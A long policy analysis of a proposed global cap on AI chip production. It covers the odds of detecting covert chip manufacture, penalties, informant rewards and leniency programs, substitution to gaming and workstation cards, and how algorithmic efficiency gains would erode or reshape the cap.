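Recent work on verifying AI agreements assesses which methods are feasible but doesn't estimate the probability of detecting undeclared chip production. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that factories for leading AI chips are too large and complex to build covertly today, and they expect this to hold for the coming years. For known factories, they think tracking each chip from fabrication to installation is technically sufficient, but they don't estimate how often it would fail.

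Once illegal chips leave the factory, they could disappear among existing ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data linking 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace much of the remainder, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. A secret batch of 100,000 would be easy to miss among those. Deterrence depends on the chance of being caught and the size of the penalty. Koopmanschap and Barten don't estimate the first, and they leave open how governments should respond to a violation.

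*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives rough feasibility ratings for many verification methods. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programs to be effective, including for checking claims about chip production, but a feasibility rating can't be used as a value for *p* in the formula.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, explains how to combine such estimates once they exist. A cheater needs only one way around the rules and will choose the safest, so the overall probability of detection is roughly that of the weakest check. If inspectors would catch 90 percent of unreported wafers but only 10 percent of good chips reported as faulty, governments should base the fine on a 10 percent chance of detection. This is a simplification, since the safest method may also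 be expensive or work only for small numbers of chips.

The closest available evidence on the probability of detection comes from chip smuggling. The cases that Epoch AI found in indictments and press investigations add up to less than half of its median estimate of total smuggling, and prosecutors have not proved all of them. The detection rate for secret production may be quite different, because smugglers divert lawfully made chips. Until better evidence exists, it would be prudent to set penalties as if the probability of detection were 10 percent, and to work to make the actual probability much higher.

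### Rewards for informants and leniency for the first to confess

One inexpensive way to raise it is to pay people who know about a violation. Stigler gives a formula for the chance that a secret gets out:

*chance of discovery = 1 − (1 − chance that any one person reveals it)^(number of people who know)*

Stigler applied the formula to customers who receive secret discounts, but it also fits employees. Suppose 100 people know about illegal chips, and each has a 0.1 percent chance of reporting them. The chance of discovery is then 9.5 percent, and the fine must be about $655,000 per chip to deter production. If a reward raises each person's chance of reporting to 1 percent, the chance of discovery rises to 63 percent and a fine of about $30,000 per chip is enough. The formula assumes that people decide independently, so it overstates the chance of discovery if they all fear the same boss.

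Rewards also make it more expensive to buy people's silence. If an informant can collect $10 million, a company may have to offer each of those 100 people about as much to keep quiet, or $1 billion in total. The government pays only when somebody reports a violation, and can take the money from the fine. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include protection for whistleblowers. Protection matters because an informant may never work in the industry again, but it doesn't compensate for a lost career the way a large reward would.

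Leniency programs apply similar pressure to companies. In antitrust law, the first member of a cartel to confess usually receives a much lower penalty or none, so each member worries that another will confess first. Suppose a foundry and a memory maker have each earned $3.5 billion from illegal chips and would each face a $10 billion fine. The first to confess gives up its profit but pays no fine. If inspectors have a 5 percent chance of discovering the scheme, the foundry should confess if it thinks the memory maker is more than 22 percent likely to confess. If inspectors have a 20 percent chance, that threshold falls to about 7 percent. If they have more than a 26 percent chance, the foundry should confess even if it is certain the memory maker won't.

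The antitrust evidence on leniency programs is encouraging but limited. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, examined every American cartel indictment and similar charge over 20 years and found patterns consistent with better detection and deterrence. Nobody can count the cartels that remain secret, so Miller inferred the effect from the rate of discoveries over time. Borrell, Jimenez and Garcia, in *Evaluating Antitrust Leniency Programs*, used data from up to 59 countries over 14 years and found that leniency programs raised business people's ratings of the effectiveness of antitrust policy by 10 to 21 percent. These ratings measure opinion, but deterrence depends on the opinion of potential offenders.

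But research on the European Commission's first leniency program, from 1996, found no clear sign that it made collusion harder. Economists have estimated that 80 to 90 percent of leniency applications to the US Justice Department came after it had opened an investigation. In theory, leniency can increase the number of cartels if penalties are low and confessions take up time that investigators would have spent on other cases. A chip authority should therefore add leniency to its inspections without cutting their budget. It should also deny leniency to a company that organized the scheme, because otherwise a company could recruit partners, take the profit and then report them.

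### When a government backs the overproduction

All these penalties depend on the government where the factory stands wanting to stop the cheating. If it ordered the extra chips itself, it can refund the fine, protect the managers and prosecute informants for revealing state secrets. A reward would then have to include asylum for the informant and probably their family.

Other countries also can't seize chips on that government's territory. Without seizure, the penalty per chip must exceed

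*(V − C) ÷ p*

With an 80 percent chance of detection, the penalty needed to deter overproduction is $87,500 per chip if the authorities can't seize the chip, compared with $7,500 if they can. Even $87,500 may be far too low, because a government that believes the chips will give it a military advantage could value them at much more than the market price.

The remaining penalties withhold things the country needs. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists restrictions on lithography machines and on materials such as silicon wafers, along with surveillance for new factories. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues adds sanctions and visa bans, and lets its members disrupt dangerous AI projects if necessary. Governments could also make payments that stop when a country breaks the rules.

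How quickly such measures work depends on what other countries withhold. A factory can keep using the lithography machines it already has, so a ban on new ones mainly prevents expansion. A country that imports high-bandwidth memory would have to stop making most AI chips once its stocks ran out. A government that planned to cheat could stockpile memory first or develop its own suppliers, so withholding memory may become less effective over the years. The countries that withhold supplies also lose revenue, and may resume sales early unless others share the losses.

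A government might still hesitate to cheat if it wanted to keep the cheating secret. The online essay *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* applies the cryptographic idea of a "covert adversary", which cheats only if it is unlikely to be caught. Even a powerful state may fit this description if discovery would hurt it more than the extra chips would help.

For the United States or China, the most serious penalty might be the end of the agreement, since few countries could impose effective sanctions on either. Suppose each values the other's restraint at $200 billion a year, and a year of secret production is worth $300 billion to the one that cheats. If the cheater has a 25 percent chance of being discovered, and discovery would end a treaty with ten years left, its expected loss is $500 billion, which is more than it gains. With five years left, the expected loss is $250 billion,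 so cheating is profitable.

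## Allowing for a shift to hardware the cap does not cover

Penalties can deter people from dealing in illegal chips, but buyers can also get around a cap legally. A cap has to define an AI chip, and under any definition, some hardware just outside that definition can do part of the same work.

Nvidia's gaming and workstation cards can substitute for its data-center chips because they share much of the same design. Makers can also build processors that fall just under the cap's performance threshold, or return to older designs. An A100 calculates about a third as fast as an H100, so if the cap covered only chips at least half as fast as an H100, makers could sell three A100s in place of each H100. CPUs, which are general-purpose processors, are a weaker substitute, but they can run small AI models.

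Few proposals deal with a shift to hardware the cap does not cover. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, and only the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would restrict exports of non-AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer graphics cards and CPUs out of their own analysis.

### The backstop price

If hardware outside the cap does the same work at three times the old cost, buyers in the running example switch to it at $120,000. A capped chip can't sell for much more than this backstop price, so the price would never reach the $160,000 predicted for an elasticity of one half. At $120,000 buyers want about 11.5 million chips, the cap allows 10 million, and uncapped hardware does the work of the other 1.5 million.

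The added rent falls from $1.2 trillion to $800 billion a year. Cheating also pays less, so at a 25 percent chance of detection the necessary fine falls from $440,000 to $320,000 per chip. But the cap achieves less too, because the backstop limits how much computing any cap can prevent:

*largest possible cut in new computing = 1 − (old price ÷ backstop price)^elasticity*

If buyers can get as much computing as they want from uncapped hardware at three times the old price, the cap can reduce new computing by at most 42 percent when the elasticity of demand is one half, 67 percent when it is one, and 89 percent when it is two. At an elasticity of one half, governments could not halve new computing however few chips they allowed.

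The next table shows how much work would move to uncapped hardware if demand grew by 40 percent a year and the cap stayed at 10 million. The figures are in millions of capped chips' worth of computing.

| Year | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 12.6 | 3.1 | 0 |
| 4 | 21.7 | 8.3 | 0 |

Once buyers start to switch, total new computing grows by 40 percent a year again, although the cap hasn't changed. A safety valve at $120,000 would allow the same amount of new computing, but governments would sell the extra permits and could track the extra chips.

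### Chips built to fit under American limits

American export controls show how quickly makers design around a definition. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that exceeded limits on both computing speed and the speed of links to other chips. A month later Nvidia offered the A800, an A100 with its links slowed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. The H800, a similar version of the H100, followed in 2023. Both kept their full speed for AI calculations. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, partly by organizing the work so that the slower links mattered less.

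In October 2023 the US government dropped its limit on the speed of links between chips and tightened its limit on computing power. The new rule covered the A800, the H800 and even Nvidia's best gaming card, the RTX 4090. Nvidia responded with the RTX 4090 D, which was about a tenth slower and just under the new limit, and with the H20. The H20 has only about 15 percent of the H100's computing speed, but its memory is larger and faster, so it is poor for training but good for running finished models. The government required a license for the H20 in April 2025, and Nvidia wrote down $4.5 billion as a result. A few months later the government agreed to allow sales.

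Officials took about eleven months to restrict the A800 and more than a year to restrict the H20. If a cap took as long to update, makers could sell millions of uncapped chips in the meantime. A limit on one feature also encourages designers to weaken only that feature, as they did with chip-to-chip links and then with computing speed.

### Comparing cards with data-center chips

The memory, link and power figures below are Nvidia's specifications. The B300's price is one eighth of the $550,000 American server price, so it includes a share of the server's cost, which a card buyer pays separately. The card prices are Chinese and come from Tom's Hardware and TechSpot's *Graphics card prices jump by up to 20% in China* (2026).

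| Chip | Price | Memory | Memory speed | Link to other chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 (data center) | about $69,000 | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | 1,800 GB/s | up to 1,400 W |
| RTX 6000 Pro (workstation) | 50,000 yuan (about $7,000) in early 2026 | 96 GB | 1.8 TB/s | 128 GB/s | 600 W |
| RTX 5080 (gaming) | 11,999 yuan ($1,773) in July 2026 | 16 GB | 1 TB/s | 128 GB/s | 360 W |

In early 2026, three RTX 6000 Pro cards offered as much memory as a B300 for less than a third of the price.

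Such cards are well suited to running a finished model. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 70 gigabytes at one byte per weight, so it fits on one RTX 6000 Pro. Users' requests are independent, so a company can put a copy of the model on every card with little connection between the cards. The card reads nearly the whole model from memory to produce each token, so memory speed limits it to about 26 tokens per second for a single user, compared with 114 on a B300. The card is about four times slower but costs a tenth as much. A server CPU typically reads its memory at less than a tenth of the B300's speed.

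The advantage shrinks for the largest models. A model with a trillion weights would need 11 of these cards or four B300s, and the cards would have to pass data to each other for every token.

Training depends much more on the links between chips. In the simplest method, each chip processes a different part of the data, and then all the chips combine their corrections to the model. For the 70-billion-weight model, the corrections take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. A B300 can send that much in about 0.16 seconds and an RTX 6000 Pro in 2.2 seconds. A home internet connection that uploads 100 megabits per second would need more than three hours. Engineers can exchange corrections less often or compress them, but otherwise the chips sit idle during each exchange.

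IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a think-tank report from before GPT-5's release, estimated that data-center chips would train large models about three times as fast as consumer cards in 2025 and five times as fast in 2035. It also put the price of a high-end consumer card at less than a tenth of a data-center chip's. On those figures, consumer cards should already be the cheaper way to train large models. Large American companies still buy data-center chips, so the costs the comparison leaves out, such as networking, electricity and engineering, must be high. Nvidia's software license also forbids using its gaming cards in data centers.

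A cap would give Nvidia less reason to forbid the use of consumer cards for AI. IAPS points out that chipmakers gain by keeping these cards poor at AI, because companies then buy the expensive chips, but that this could change if consumer cards became the only way to sell to China. Under a global cap, once a chipmaker had sold its whole quota, consumer cards would be its only way to sell more in any country.

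### China's demand for workstation cards in 2026

Chinese technology companies have bought more than a million gaming and workstation cards for AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia GPUs in a single year*. They did so even though China doubled its own production of AI chips in 2026.

Demand then jumped. Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026) reported in October that the three companies had ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500s, a new workstation card that American rules allow in China, at about $11,400 each. Total Chinese orders exceeded six million. One Reuters source said that Nvidia could make at most three million for the whole world in 2027, and another said that partners might receive only 5 to 10 percent of what they had requested. Two weeks later, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can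 only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order* put deliveries over the next few months in the tens of thousands.

These orders probably overstate demand, as orders often do in a shortage. Prices are better evidence that the substitutes are scarce too. The RTX 6000 Pro, which American rules bar from China, more than doubled in price there in 2026. The price of the RTX 5080 rose 20 percent in July. In October, Yicai Global's *Prices of High-End Consumer Discrete Graphics Cards at Shenzhen Huaqiangbei Market Rise* (2026) attributed rapid price increases at Shenzhen's largest electronics market to the data-center boom.

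Earlier reports described Chinese companies using modified gaming cards to run models. In December, Liu's *Nvidia's Desktop Chips Become China's Fallback for AI Training* reported that ByteDance and others had recently found they could also train models by connecting large numbers of desktop chips. If this works for their largest models, the backstop price for training may be much lower than the weak links between these chips suggest.

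### Two backstop prices under the example cap

Training and running models have different backstop prices, because a buyer needs more cards to replace a chip in training. Ignoring interest and engineering costs,

*backstop price = cards needed × (card price + running costs of a card) − running costs of a capped chip*

Suppose a card costs $11,400 to buy and, over four years, $12,000 to run, while a capped chip costs $24,000 to run over the same period. If it takes three cards to replace one chip for running models, the backstop price is $46,200. If it takes six cards to replace one for training, the backstop price is $116,400. These card counts are guesses, but the gap between the two prices has a large effect on the cap.

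Suppose half of the demand for chips is for training and half is for running models, both with a price elasticity of one. Without substitutes, the cap would double the price to $80,000 and halve both uses. With enough gaming cards available, the price would rise only to $46,200. Companies would run most of their models on about 22 million cards and use the capped chips mainly for training. New computing for training would fall by only 13 percent, so a cap meant to slow the training of more capable models would hardly do so, even if nobody trained models on gaming cards.

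At first there would not be enough cards. If AI companies got all three million RTX Pro 5500s that Nvidia can make in 2027, those cards would do the work of a million chips. The chip price would settle at about $72,700, and each card would be worth about $20,200 to a company running models. Gamers and designers would have to outbid AI companies for similar hardware.

This protection might last only a year or two, because the cap would free factory capacity for more cards. A B200 uses two logic dies of about 800 square millimeters each, while an RTX 6000 Pro uses one of 750. If the capped chips resembled the B200, the 10 million that makers could no longer produce would free enough capacity for about 20 million cards. The cards need no advanced packaging or high-bandwidth memory. Ordinary graphics memory is also scarce in 2026, but memory makers could convert some of their idle lines to it.

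### Training on scattered machines

People could also pool hardware they already own. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes two ways of doing so. Large companies already combine several of their own data centers to train leading models. Volunteers or small firms can instead connect their machines over the internet, with nobody in control of the whole run.

Research institutions have made the first method work across organizations. *From Pilots to Production* (2026) describes how three American national laboratories jointly continued training Llama models with up to 70 billion weights. They split the data evenly and used different brands of chip at different sites. Continuing a model's training is much less work than training one from scratch, and all three laboratories have powerful AI hardware.

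Training over the internet is far behind training in data centers. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes an early success in which volunteers with consumer hardware finished in 22 days a run that would have taken a server with eight data-center chips more than three months. A public run in 2025 trained a model with 7.5 billion weights. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) finds the results promising mainly for models of a few billion weights, because delays between distant machines hold back larger ones. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale*, even the largest models trained this way used about a thousandth of the computation of a leading model such as Grok 4.

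Demand for computing is so high that training over the internet would have to improve a great deal before it could undermine a cap. A company that fills one building with cards the cap does not cover is the more immediate problem, because it avoids the slow internet connections.

### Plan A's estimate for phones and computers

Plan A estimates that training a leading model on ordinary devices would take about 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers, according to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Alexander argues that not even the Chinese government could enlist that many in secret. The share would shrink if the number of devices grew, so Plan A calls for considering limits once production is heading for twice its current level. At present growth rates, production would reach that level in the mid-2030s, but an economic boom driven by AI could make this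 happen sooner.

By then buyers might also have more reason to try switching to hardware the cap does not cover. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario, quotes a provision that would limit computing production to fourfold growth per year, with expensive permits by 2032. Companies without permits would look for substitutes, as Chinese companies do now.

The estimate is reassuring about phones and laptops but less so about workstation cards. Alexander is right that a device cheaper than an H100 can't contain one, but several cheaper chips can do much of its work. If an RTX Pro 5500 did a quarter of the work of an H100, three million of them would do the work of 750,000 H100s, more than SpaceX used for its own AI at the end of 2025. A handful of companies could buy that many without involving any households.

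### A wider definition, redesigned chips or a tax

Governments could extend the cap to every card with a lot of memory, or they could limit total computing capacity and count each processor by its speed and memory. Counting capacity would remove the threshold that chips could be designed to stay below, but officials would have to decide how much weight to give memory. The H20 shows that speed alone can be a misleading measure. Either change would also cover hardware that film studios, engineers and gamers use, and would add many more products and sellers to inspect.

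IAPS advised officials to keep the distinction between data-center and consumer chips for now, because designers can exploit almost any technical definition. The orders for the RTX Pro 5500 weaken that advice, since buyers can fill data centers with a workstation card however its maker labels it.

Chipmakers could instead redesign consumer chips so that they were useless for training. Plan A would not limit such chips, so this would burden ordinary users the least. Nvidia has already removed the fast links from its gaming cards. But Chinese workshops add memory to gaming cards, and miners defeated Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining, so any restriction would have to be built into the silicon. Removing the circuits that do AI calculations would also affect games, which use them to sharpen images. New designs take years, and existing cards would remain in use.

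A tax on substitutes would work sooner. It raises the backstop price, and the amount needed is

*tax per card = (intended chip price − untaxed backstop price) ÷ cards needed per chip*

Governments would have to tax each card about $11,300, roughly its full price, to let the chip price rise to $80,000 when three cards replace a chip and the untaxed backstop is $46,200. In the second year, with the chip price heading for $112,000, the tax would have to be $21,900. If the tax were proportional to memory and a 96-gigabyte card owed $11,300, an RTX 5080 would owe about $1,900, more than it costs. Exempting households would spare gamers, but resellers would pay people to buy cards for them, much as they bought up graphics cards in 2020.

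Workstation cards with large memories seem the best place to start, because they are expensive and AI companies order them by the hundred thousand. Governments could count those cards under the cap from the first day and require a license for bulk purchases of gaming cards. They could use a tax during the years before redesigned chips were ready, but they would have to raise it regularly as demand grew.

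## Allowing for the efficiency gains that scarcity provokes

Buyers can also respond to a cap by getting more work out of the chips they have. The economist John Hicks argued in *The Theory of Wages* (1932) that when one input becomes more expensive relative to others, inventors look for ways to use less of it. Economists call this induced innovation. Under the example cap, a method that saves one chip is worth $80,000 to an AI company, twice as much as before, so the company should assign more researchers to finding such methods.

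*Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) showed that scarcity can also discourage invention, because there are fewer units of a scarce input to improve. The outcome depends on how easily other inputs can replace the scarce one. If little else can do an AI chip's work, the high price has more influence than the small number of chips, and researchers try to get more out of each chip. If gaming cards can easily replace it, researchers may improve software for those cards instead.

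Some progress under a cap would have happened anyway, and some would happen because chips were scarce. Scarcity would also prevent some progress by leaving researchers with too few chips for their experiments. All of this affects how capable AI becomes under the cap, but only the gains and losses that scarcity causes change how far a capped world falls behind an uncapped one.

### How fast efficiency is improving

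The cost of reaching a given score on an AI test falls about 13-fold a year, according to Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of research at Epoch AI. They tracked the cheapest way to reach given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. In early 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75 percent on a set of PhD-level science questions for 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents per question. The price falls fastest, by about 75-fold a year, just after a model first reaches a score. Two years later, the rate has slowed to 4.7-fold a year.

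Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated progress in training instead. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into one capability score per model, and assumed that

*capability = k × log(training computation) + b*

Here *k* is how much extra computation helps, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated *k* from families of Llama models, which differ in size but share a training method, and then calculated how fast *b* had risen among the leading models. The computation needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year, with a range from no improvement to 50-fold.

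The central estimate implies that if developers stopped increasing training computation, capability would still rise by about 0.3 units a year, compared with 0.55 in recent years. Progress would therefore continue at slightly more than half its recent rate, provided better algorithms don't depend on more computing.

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan attributes most of the growth in capability over the past few years to better algorithms, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), a Chinese report on the essay. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.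 But Kaplan considers computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

These figures measure different things. The 13-fold figure is based on the price of using a model, so it also reflects cheaper hardware, thinner profit margins and any losses that investors cover. The sixfold figure covers training and excludes models trained on a larger model's output. Measures based on pretraining loss miss gains from later training. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had the same loss, but their score on Anthropic's capability index rose from 130 to 140.5. *What's going on with AI progress and trends as of 5 2025* (2025) puts yearly progress at threefold or a little less when measured by loss, and about 4.5-fold when measured on useful tasks.

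The next table shows how quickly such gains would make up for the example cap. It assumes, as before, that output without a cap would grow by 40 percent a year.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time needed to make up for halved output | One year's gain covers the shortfall through |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 7.6 months | year 2 |
| 6-fold | 4.6 months | year 4 |
| 13-fold | 3.2 months | year 6 |

In the fourth year, for example, uncapped output would be 5.5 times the cap, which a single year of sixfold progress more than covers.

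A cap of this size would therefore not keep AI at its present level for even a year. It could still delay AI, because companies in an uncapped world would have the same efficiency gains and more chips. To stop the gap between the capped and uncapped worlds from growing, scarcity would have to speed up efficiency gains from sixfold to 8.4-fold a year. If a lack of chips for experiments instead slowed the gains to fivefold, new chips in the fourth year would do about 9.5 times less work than without the cap.

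### What Chinese developers did with fewer chips

American export controls offer a partial test of induced innovation. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a report from the think tank CSIS, projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China about 4.6 million, many of them weaker. It predicted that China would respond by looking for algorithms that need less computing power.

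The best-known case is DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024. DeepSeek reported that training took about 2.8 million chip-hours, or $5.6 million at $2 per chip-hour, not counting earlier research and experiments. Meta had used about 31 million chip-hours for Llama 3.1 405B, which scored lower on most of DeepSeek's tests.

Most of the difference came from a design called mixture of experts. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, while the Llama model uses all 405 billion of its weights. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take half the memory of the usual 16-bit ones, and compressed the data that the model keeps in memory while generating text. DeepSeek's engineers reserved 20 of each H800's 132 processing units for moving data, to cope with the chip's slow links.

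Only the work on data movement is clearly a response to American rules. Any developer would want the other savings, and Google researchers had applied mixture of experts to language models years earlier. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 17 innovations behind V3 and found that DeepSeek had developed five of them. The true share may be lower, since companies tend to cite their own work.

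DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was the company's problem and that money never had been. He also estimated that Chinese developers needed about four times as much computing as the best foreign ones to get the same result, because their training methods and their use of data were each about half as efficient. If he was right, almost two years of export controls had not made Chinese developers more efficient than their American competitors.

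Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that DeepSeek's V3 was roughly as good as American models seven to ten months older and that its cost was in line with the industry's trend. Amodei runs a competitor and favors export controls, but later evidence supports his argument. Both OpenAI models in the science-test comparison, and the Claude models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, came from companies with far more computing power than DeepSeek. These companies are an imperfect comparison group because chips were expensive for them too in 2026.

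Researchers also borrow ideas from other countries. An American researcher introduced Muon, a method for adjusting a model's weights during training, and the Chinese company Moonshot adapted it for very large models. The online post *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* credits Muon with roughly doubling training efficiency.

Chip scarcity probably influenced which improvements Chinese developers worked on, but there is no good evidence that it made them improve faster overall. Under a global cap, they would also have fewer ideas to borrow, because nobody would have plenty of chips to test new methods at large scale.

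### How far research effort can replace chips

Barnett estimated how much computation it took to develop 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers could have developed about half of them with no more than eight H100s, and a quarter took almost no computation. Barnett concludes that limits on computing alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that scarcity might turn researchers toward innovations that need less computing.

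However, the hardware needed to develop a typical innovation roughly doubles each year and could reach about 1,000 H100s by 2028. Barnett's figures also leave out failed experiments and many of the larger tests of whether an idea works at scale. But 1,000 chips are a ten-thousandth of one year's output under the example cap, so a well-funded company could still run such experiments, though fewer of them.

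A cap could slow progress in another way if new methods help mainly in large training runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The older design needed about 8 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. They estimate by extrapolation that 88 percent of the efficiency gains they could explain up to 2023, measured logarithmically, came from two changes that help more at larger scale.

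These experiments used models with fewer than 30 million weights, so their results have to be extrapolated a long way. If they hold at larger scales, some of the gains credited to better algorithms come from larger training runs, and a cap that kept runs from growing would reduce those gains. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, expects the effect to be small when companies measure progress every few months, but a cap might last for years, which would give the effect more time to add up.

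Recent studies differ on how well research labor can replace computing. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) fits two models to data from AI companies. Labor replaces computing easily in one model but hardly does so in the other, which allows for the growing size of leading-edge experiments. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also describes the evidence on computing as mixed.

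Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula that lies between these extremes:

*speed of software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research computing^0.45*

If computing is halved and research labor stays the same, progress is 27 percent slower, so a sixfold yearly gain becomes about 3.7-fold. Companies would need 76 percent more research labor to make up for it. In the earlier example, the cap leaves the world with 25 percent less computing after one year and 63 percent less after four. If research keeps its share of the chips, progress is 12 percent slower after one year and 36 percent slower after four.

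Those figures probably understate the slowdown, because AI systems now do part of the research and need chips to run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists computing for both experiments and running models as possible bottlenecks. Better software would relieve some of this pressure. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing supported about 1.8 times as much agent work.

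### What efficiency does to the price of a chip

If every chip does twice the work, each owner has twice as much computing to use or sell, but so does everyone else, and the price of computing falls. By the same demand formula as before,

*new chip value ÷ old chip value = gain × gain^(−1/elasticity)*

The table shows what a doubling does to the example cap in its first year.

| Elasticity | Change in chip value | Chip price | Added rent per year |
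|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | halves | $160,000 → $80,000 | $1.2 trillion → $400 billion |
| 1 | none | $80,000 → $80,000 | $400 billion → $400 billion |
| 2 | up 41% | $56,600 → $80,000 | $166 billion → $400 billion |

All three prices end at $80,000 because the doubling of computing per chip exactly makes up for the halved output. Buyers again have as much computing as they would have bought without the cap, so the amount one chip used to do returns to its old price of $40,000, and a chip that does twice as much costs $80,000.

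Larger efficiency gains widen the gap between prices at different elasticities of demand. After a sixfold gain, with no other growth in demand, a chip would be worth about $139,000 at an elasticity of two but only $27,000 at an elasticity of one half. In the second case, buyers would want 8 million chips at the old price of $40,000, so the cap would no longer bind.

Efficiency gains therefore don't reliably weaken the incentive to cheat. With a 25 percent chance of detection, doubling efficiency lowers the fine needed to deter cheating from $440,000 to $200,000 per chip if the elasticity is one half, but raises it from $130,000 to $200,000 if the elasticity is two.

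Prices from late 2026 are weak evidence for the higher elasticities. If profit margins stayed the same, the autumn's rise in the B200's rent and fall in Anthropic's token prices imply that each chip-hour began producing about 2.9 times as many tokens while becoming more valuable. If nothing else had changed, the formula would give an elasticity of about 1.6, but the supply of chips and the uses for AI both grew in those months. Research that lets AI do new kinds of work raises demand for computing directly, and so raises the value of a chip at any elasticity.

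### Lowering the cap over time

Governments could lower the cap as chips do more work:

*next year's cap = this year's cap × allowed growth in work from new chips ÷ growth in work per chip*

If chip efficiency improved sixfold a year, regulators would have to keep lowering the cap to hold the total work from each year's new chips constant. A cap of 10 million chips in the first year would have to fall to 1.7 million in the second, 280,000 in the third and 46,000 in the fourth.

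Even this would not stop AI from advancing, because better software also improves chips already in use. The 30 million chips in data centers after the first year would do six times as much work a year later, even if factories made no more. Only limits on how owners use chips, or a program to retire them, could prevent that. Gaming and workstation cards would benefit from the same software, so the backstop price would stay roughly the same. A sharply lower cap would therefore lead most buyers to use those cards instead.

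A more modest aim would be to let the work done by new chips grow fourfold a year. With sixfold efficiency gains, the second-year cap would be 6.7 million chips. But across the range of efficiency gains that Ho and colleagues report, the right cap could be from 800,000 to 40 million. A treaty could specify in advance how to update the cap, but it could hardly specify the numbers.

Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest a way to update limits on training runs that could also work for a production cap. An expert panel would lower the limit when a model reached a given score on a broad set of capability tests with less computing than earlier models had needed. The panel would also leave a safety margin, because the tests are imprecise. It would need the power to act quickly, much as the European Commission can change the computing thresholds in the EU's AI Act without a full vote of Parliament.

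Developers would then have a reason to hide their progress. Kaplan warns that a company could make its pretraining loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, whereas making a finished model less capable would hurt sales. Officials should therefore base the adjustment on tests of finished models and audited records of the chips used to train them.

Current laws show how quickly a fixed compute threshold becomes outdated. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which leaves out most of the Claude models released in 2026. Since June, Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10^25, according to 机器之心. If the compute needed for training falls sixfold a year, that tenfold cut would offset only about 15 months of progress.

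### Why Plan A prefers hardware to algorithms

A cap on chips rewards progress in algorithms, and so would the bonus that *AI Cap-and-Trade* proposes for companies that use less electricity than a benchmark. Plan A is meant to do the opposite and have AI advance through more hardware, because inspectors can count chips, while a secret project can copy an algorithm. In its scenario, such a project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents in early 2029, out of some 200 million worldwide, of which roughly half would serve AI research. By Tadepalli's formula, the project would make software progress about 9 percent as fast as everyone else, even if its labor were equally productive.

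That slow pace protects other countries only if the project has to invent its own methods. Plan A would require developers to publish theirs, on the reasoning that anyone with enough chips to use them would be under inspection. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic's figures undermine this reasoning. If an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, 32,000 of them could complete 10^26 operations in three months, and 500,000 could do so in about six days. One reply to the post concludes that secret projects would be easier than Plan A assumes, so the pause could not last as long. Another reply points out that Anthropic's statement covers most of the year's Claude models, and that the strongest may have needed more operations.

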